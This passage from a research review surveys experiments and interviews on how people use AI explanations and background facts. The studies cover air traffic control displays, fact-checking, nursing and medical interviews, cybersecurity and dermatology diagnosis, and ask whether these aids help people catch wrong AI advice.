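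A thesis, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, tested displays of the AI's reasoning on ten people, using still traffic scenes. Participants understood the AI's decisions better when they had more information about it. The experiment didn't establish whether they also became better at recognising bad decisions.

### Taking the diagram away after training

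Borst and colleagues tested whether people keep what they learn from the diagram. They recruited 16 aerospace students with no practice in controlling traffic, and later excluded two whose results differed greatly from the rest. Everyone attended a half-hour lecture on rules of thumb, such as sending a slower aircraft behind a faster one. One group then practised with an ordinary radar screen. The other group's lecture and exercises included the diagram, which shows why such a rule works. In a typical crossing, passing behind takes only a small turn and leaves more clear space.

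The researchers removed the diagram on the second day, gave both groups more practice, and then tested them on five conflicts. No AI gave advice, so the experiment measured unaided performance. Both groups had also learned the rules, which are domain explanations in words, so the comparison shows what the diagram added beyond the rules.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they recognised conflicts or chose solutions. However, people who had trained with the diagram sent aircraft on significantly shorter routes in four of the five scenarios. They also weighed possible solutions against the wider goals of the job, such as avoiding new conflicts, in 11 of their 35 test runs, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. In one scenario, where a third aircraft meant that the usual rule no longer worked, three of the seven people trained without the diagram chose the wrong solution,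 compared with one of the seven trained with it.

These results suggest that the diagram taught people to think about more than the immediate conflict, but the evidence on their reasoning is fairly weak. It comes from transcripts of participants thinking aloud. Two evaluators classified the transcripts without knowing who had trained with the diagram, but no separate analyst checked their classification. The test also took place only two days after the first lesson.

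Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* that novice pilots who used a similar display did better at first than those who didn't. By the end, the two groups' performance was not significantly different.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022), had more favourable results. 45 students used new displays that showed the limits on altitude as well as heading. They understood and solved conflicts better than with a simplified version of controllers' current screens. Because the students were solving the conflicts themselves, this supports the claim that such displays make the task easier, but not the claim that they help people reject wrong advice.

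### Fields without exact limits

Simulators have advantages over experiments with trivia questions. Controllers work under time pressure, and a poor decision creates another conflict they have to solve. Participants in the 2017 experiment had ten training runs, and the European trials used professional controllers. A display that takes practice to read would probably look useless in a ten-minute online study.

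The samples are small, however. With eight people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. The experiments could therefore have missed useful effects in many of the comparisons with non-significant results. They also leave out the most direct test, which would give people dangerous advice and compare those who have the diagram with those who don't.

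Air traffic control suits these displays unusually well because the required separation is a fixed number and software can project where each aircraft will go. Some limits in medicine can also be calculated. A display could mark doses that are too high for a patient's weight and kidney function, and a doctor could check an AI's prescription at a glance. But no similar calculation can rule out a wrong diagnosis when several diseases fit the symptoms. A lender's display could mark repayments that exceed an applicant's income, but it couldn't show which applicants will lose their jobs. In law, software can calculate a filing deadline, but a judge's decision to admit a piece of evidence depends on interpretation.

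## Observation and interviews: what users read, skip and ask for

A background fact or a marked conflict zone can't help users catch an error if they never look at it. Most experiments on AI advice record what people decide but not what they read. Some researchers have timed people, logged their clicks or asked them to think aloud, which makes it easier to see what they read and what they skip. Others have interviewed professionals about what information they want, though people don't always use the information they ask for.

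### A test hidden in the explanation

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* began as a comparison of ways to present explanations, but became a study of attention when the researchers found that many participants had barely looked at them. Each of the 283 people in the analysis judged whether 15 university students in Portugal would finish their degrees or drop out. For each student, they saw a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw how much each item in the table had counted towards the suggestion. Because these explanations described the model's reasons, the study shows how people treat material beside an AI's answer, but not how they treat domain facts in particular.

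In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations. It told participants to choose the option that went against both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction.

The instruction appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone who got it had already chosen the right answer and the AI had agreed with them, so they had little reason to read further. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that 87% of people ignore explanations. The researchers decided that the instruction was a poor test of whether people took the task seriously, but that it did show most people don't read every explanation in detail. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds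 on the explanation.

Accuracy still rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. These figures include the group that got no explanation, so they don't show that a quick look at an explanation is enough. The researchers had also set the AI's accuracy at 73%, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Final choices that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases.

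When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they took only about half as long over their final one and changed their answer in only 0.68% of those cases. The explanations gave them little reason to change it, since they only described how the AI had reached the answer people already favoured. A fact that contradicted the shared answer might lead more people to change it, but only if they noticed the fact. Someone who already thinks Alicia Vikander is the right actress is unlikely to study a note on her nationality once the AI has named her too.

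The three kinds of explanation contained the same information in different formats. The table compares each with giving no explanation. The last column covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first choice.

| Format | Time spent on the final choice | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights in the table | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times as high (not significant) |
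| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times as high |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times as high |

The odds are uncertain, and for text the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 22. But the formats that held people's attention longest also changed their minds most, and not always for the better. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. People with experience of AI were more selective, at 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers ran no statistical test on these subgroups, but the figures suggest that longer reading shouldn't be taken as a sign of better checking.

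### Evidence on the same screen

People read far more in *Show me the evidence*. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and was right half the time. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and score. Everyone could open two short passages of evidence before choosing whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

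Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with links to web pages, people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The cost-benefit account would predict this difference, since the passages were one click away on the same screen and participants didn't have to search a whole web page for the relevant part.

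Other differences may have contributed. The explanations referred to the passages by number, which could have prompted people to open them, and fact-checking may feel more serious than answering trivia questions. Seriousness alone probably isn't the reason, because in an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people clicked on only about 7% of links even when the questions were about health.

In the first pilot sessions, the researchers asked participants whether a claim was true, and people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. To keep participants interested in the AI, the researchers then asked whether they would use its verdict, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People who had short, relevant evidence and enough time apparently saw little need for the AI's opinion.

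Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without a real explanation, 83% of people opened every passage, compared with 57% of those given explanations of the verdict and 55% of those given explanations of the certainty. Fewer people may therefore look at a domain fact if a designer puts an argument beside it. In this experiment, the reduced reading did no measurable harm. People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of the certainty and 35.5% with neither, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

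Participants also had trouble deciding how much to trust the evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to assume the passages were reasonably reliable. Many complained about the missing names, and some tried to judge a source's quality from its format, its language or, most often, its use of statistics. Numbers alone could make a passage seem more credible, which is a risk when a language model writes domain explanations, because an invented statistic may convince readers more than a true statement without one.

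### Did the evidence change people's minds?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun, includes the same experiment and adds a comparison. Participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the trials where they reported using the evidence and 64% of the trials where they didn't. This comparison can't establish that reading the evidence made people more critical of the AI.

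Every participant had access to the evidence and chose when to use it. An odd-sounding claim or a low certainty score could have led someone both to check the evidence and to reject the verdict. Certainty mattered, since people used 62.6% of the verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low ones. People who distrusted the AI from the start may also have checked more and agreed less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

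Participants may even have decided first and found a reason afterwards. They didn't report which information they had used until after deciding, so someone who rejected a verdict on instinct may have ticked "evidence" because it seemed the most respectable reason.

In the questionnaire at the end of the study, people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more often (*r* = −0.29). This fits the idea that distrust leads to checking, but finding that the evidence contradicted the AI may also have lowered their trust before they answered. People who trusted the AI more reported using its explanations more often (*r* = 0.26). This supports the thesis's hypothesis that using explanations goes together with willingness to rely on the AI, although the link is weak.

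It is unclear whether people who trusted the AI also followed it more. The researchers report a positive correlation across all participants (*r* = 0.43) but a negative one within each of the three groups. The groups barely differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI, so the two results can hardly both be right.

Even if the evidence caused the drop in agreement, that wouldn't prove that people were judging the verdicts better. The AI was right half the time, so a person who judged every verdict perfectly would agree with it 50% of the time, and so would a person who tossed a coin. The 50% figure combines right and wrong verdicts, and people who chose "do more research" may have been unsure of a verdict rather than convinced it was wrong. To find out what the evidence contributed, researchers would have to withhold it from some participants at random and measure agreement with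 right and wrong verdicts separately.

### What makes people look closer

Think-aloud studies give a better idea of why people turn to an explanation. Mao and Benbasat (2000), in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, analysed recordings of novices and experienced professionals who talked through their decisions while using a financial expert system. People asked for explanations when the system's output looked anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and professionals differed in how much they used explanations and what they used them for.

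A loan officer might ask for an explanation if the system said that a company with plenty of cash could not pay its bills. But many wrong answers don't look strange. If the system names an actress who starred in the film but has the wrong nationality, a user who asks only when something looks odd will not ask about it.

In Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study, 26 people predicted incomes or classified biographies. They also often gave the AI's output little weight when they had a strong view of the answer. One participant, who believed that some truck drivers earn a lot, said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction". When the AI's output matched a strong view, people decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation.

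People without a strong view read more closely, hoping to find out whether the AI was right. If they found nothing wrong, or couldn't make sense of the explanation, they usually accepted the AI's answer. One person spent a long time on an explanation and then deferred to the AI because the occupation was unfamiliar. People in this group already read the explanations, but the explanations don't include the knowledge they need to judge the answer, such as what people in that occupation normally earn.

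The clearest cases are those where a participant was right when working alone and later saw a wrong prediction from the AI. With feature-based explanations, people gave up their right answer in 8 of 14 such cases in the income task. In five of the eight, they said they had only a weak view. In the biography task, people gave up their right answer in 10 of 17 cases, and in four of the ten they disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway.

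People also used what they knew to make sense of the AI's answer. One participant saw that the AI had predicted "professor" for a biography full of medical words, realised that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. This is reasonable if the AI is right, but the same kind of reasoning can lead people to accept a wrong answer, so a fact about medical careers could either help or mislead a reader.

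Seeing two similar cases with their true answers helped people more than feature-based explanations did. People sometimes learned something about the task from these cases. For example, one person read about an organisation connected with teaching in a similar biography, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher". But the display also showed whether the AI had been right about the two cases, and the study's breakdown of individual decisions suggests this was another reason they helped.

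| AI's record on the two similar cases | Right final decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 20 of 23 |
| Wrong on one | 5 of 22 |
| Right on both | 9 of 33 |

Participants mostly overcame the AI's errors when they could see that it had failed twice on similar cases. The examples may therefore have helped more by warning people about the AI than by teaching them about incomes or professions. The study can't fully separate these effects. In the income task, for instance, two similar people whose true incomes contradict the AI's predictions may also point directly to the right answer. The counts combine two tasks and include several decisions by each person, so they are only a rough guide. Talking aloud probably made participants read more carefully than usual.

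### What professionals ask for

In interviews, professionals often ask for something close to domain explanations. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2026), Meske, Brenne and colleagues interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts. According to the researchers' observation notes, the staff needed explanations "linked to the care context and not to technical principles". None of them said they wanted to know how an algorithm works.

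Users wanted plain language that sounded like advice from a colleague, partly because some staff were still learning German. One asked for videos that show how to apply a bandage. The same person wanted help with wording, because untrained staff often hesitate to write anything in a patient's records. According to the notes, staff would accept more detail on quiet evening shifts but wanted "the bottom line" when they were busy.

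The sample was tiny, and the care institution's managers chose the participants using the researchers' criteria. The interviews also covered digital training and record-keeping in general, so they don't show how these staff would respond to wrong advice from an AI.

Meske and colleagues use the interviews to argue for what they call Explanatory AI, which answers "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Asking the first question about a recommendation assumes that the recommendation makes sense, so the answer is a justification. A nurse who gets a plausible medical reason for a wrong dose may be worse off than one who gets a technical chart and ignores it. Meske and colleagues recognise this danger and require explanations to be true and consistent with professional knowledge as well as plausible. They also describe a version that explains the subject independently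 of any AI decision, which would be a domain explanation.

Doctors and teachers made similar requests in interviews reported in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026). Nine doctors imagined using an AI that recommends drug doses, and five computer science teachers imagined using one that places students in courses. From the interviews, the researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that participants said they would take using that information.

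Participants mentioned references to sources they already trusted more often than any other kind of information. Doctors wanted research papers from the PubMed database, practice guidelines and recommendations from medical societies, and teachers wanted state standards. They planned to check the AI's output against these sources. One teacher liked a chart that put a student's score next to the state average. The average is a good example of a background fact, because teachers need it to interpret the score and it stays the same whichever course the AI recommends.

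Participants also asked who had built the system, and whether other users had accepted its recommendations and why. One doctor said that a rejection by a pain specialist would carry more weight than one by a junior doctor. A specialist's written reason might contain useful medical knowledge, but a count of acceptances would only give users another verdict to follow.

The researchers' mock-up influenced these requests. It had a search bar that supposedly led to research papers, teaching standards and information from the hospital or school, and many participants relied on it heavily when describing what they would do. The mock-up was not interactive, so nobody had to type a search, open a paper or find the relevant paragraph. The interviews are good evidence that professionals value outside sources, but they can't show how often a doctor would consult one between patients.

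Most of the actions in the catalogue would also be hard to observe, because they are changes in what someone knows or believes. Participants described about 2,190 of these changes, compared with about 200 interactions with the system and about 270 actions elsewhere, such as phoning a pharmacist. If someone reads a guideline and becomes more confident in the AI's dose, the catalogue counts that as an action whether or not the dose is right.

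In *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, Chari (2024) presents a working prototype of what the doctors described. It predicts a patient's risk of chronic kidney disease and answers questions about the prediction using the patient's data and published diabetes guidelines. Chari showed it to a panel of clinicians, whose comments had four main themes: the connection to outside medical knowledge, the clinical value of the explanations, how well they pointed to actions, and the connection to the patient's data.

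A guideline passage explains the domain, but its usefulness also depends on how software selects it. Many of the questions Chari tested were about diseases that had contributed to the model's prediction. If those diseases determine which passages appear, a doctor may see good guidance on the factors the model used but none on a factor it missed. The clinicians commented on the dashboard but did not use it to accept or reject advice, so their comments show what they valued, not what would help them catch errors.

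### Requests and habits

People who ask for trusted sources may not read them. The doctors imagined comparing the AI's dose with a guideline, but the care staff wanted only the main point when they were busy. The fact-checkers read short passages on the same screen, while people in the experiment with links seldom opened one. The researchers who hid the attention test say that, in their experience with language models, people often take into account that a source is present without considering its content. A doctor could therefore feel reassured by a guideline citation without ever opening it.

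People are also most likely to look for an explanation when an answer surprises them, but the requests in interviews suggest more routine checking. A system could serve both needs by showing one short, relevant fact and keeping the full guideline a click away. No single position on the screen for the fact would suit everyone, because people consult an AI at different points in a decision, as Dikmen's interviews with investors showed.

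### When professionals see the AI's reasons

Professionals don't necessarily benefit from the usual explanations, despite their knowledge of the subject. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) asked 139 people with knowledge of cybersecurity to decide, with an AI's help, whether to block potentially malicious web addresses. Those who saw explanations of the AI's decisions trusted it less afterwards. The explanations neither made the task feel harder nor improved performance.

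Lower trust would be useful if it came from recognising the AI's mistakes, but performance did not change, so there is no sign that it did. People may just have become warier of the system in general, as in Dikmen and Burns' lending experiment. Participants' comments suggest that they judged the addresses by their own criteria. Roch and colleagues think that seeing where the AI drew the line may have created ambiguity. An analyst who looks first at how new an address is might be unsure how to interpret an AI that gives more weight to its spelling.

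Explanations in a profession's own terms have had somewhat better results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The system explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use and marks the relevant regions of the image. Clinicians trusted it more than an ordinary system and were more confident in their own diagnoses, but the improvement in their accuracy was not statistically significant.

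*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a later eye-tracking study, found that 76 dermatologists were 84.0% accurate with the AI's predictions alone and 86.3% accurate with explanations as well (*p* = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their reported experience. Each dermatologist worked under both conditions, so practice could account for part of the gain if the explanations came second.

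These explanations are justifications, because the system points out features that support its own diagnosis. A dermatologist can still look at the marked region, see whether the feature is there, and judge what it means, but most patients can't, even if they understand every word of the explanation.

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied both kinds of user, with 623 lay people in one experiment and 153 primary care physicians in another. Participants diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help, and the researchers compared several kinds of explanation, including text written by a language model. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026.

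Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main figures from that version. The AI's written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. The explanations also often made lay people more confident, even when both they and the AI were wrong. This matches the earlier experiments, in which arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

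Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Physicians also resisted wrong advice better than lay people, though the universities involved differ on how completely. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, whereas Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that its persuasive effect faded sharply with training but did not disappear.

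MIT IMES also reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Definitions and principles are general by design, but a general principle can still be precise. "Melanomas often have uneven borders" gives the reader something to look for in the picture, unlike "the lesion shows concerning features," which could accompany almost any diagnosis.

People also relied on the AI more when they saw its explanations before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. General knowledge about skin disease would not reveal the AI's diagnosis, so this finding isn't evidence against feedforward explanations.

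Lay people and physicians did different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. According to the news site TechFeed, lay people distinguished melanomas from moles, while physicians chose between diseases such as eczema and Lyme disease. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the tasks rather than medical training.
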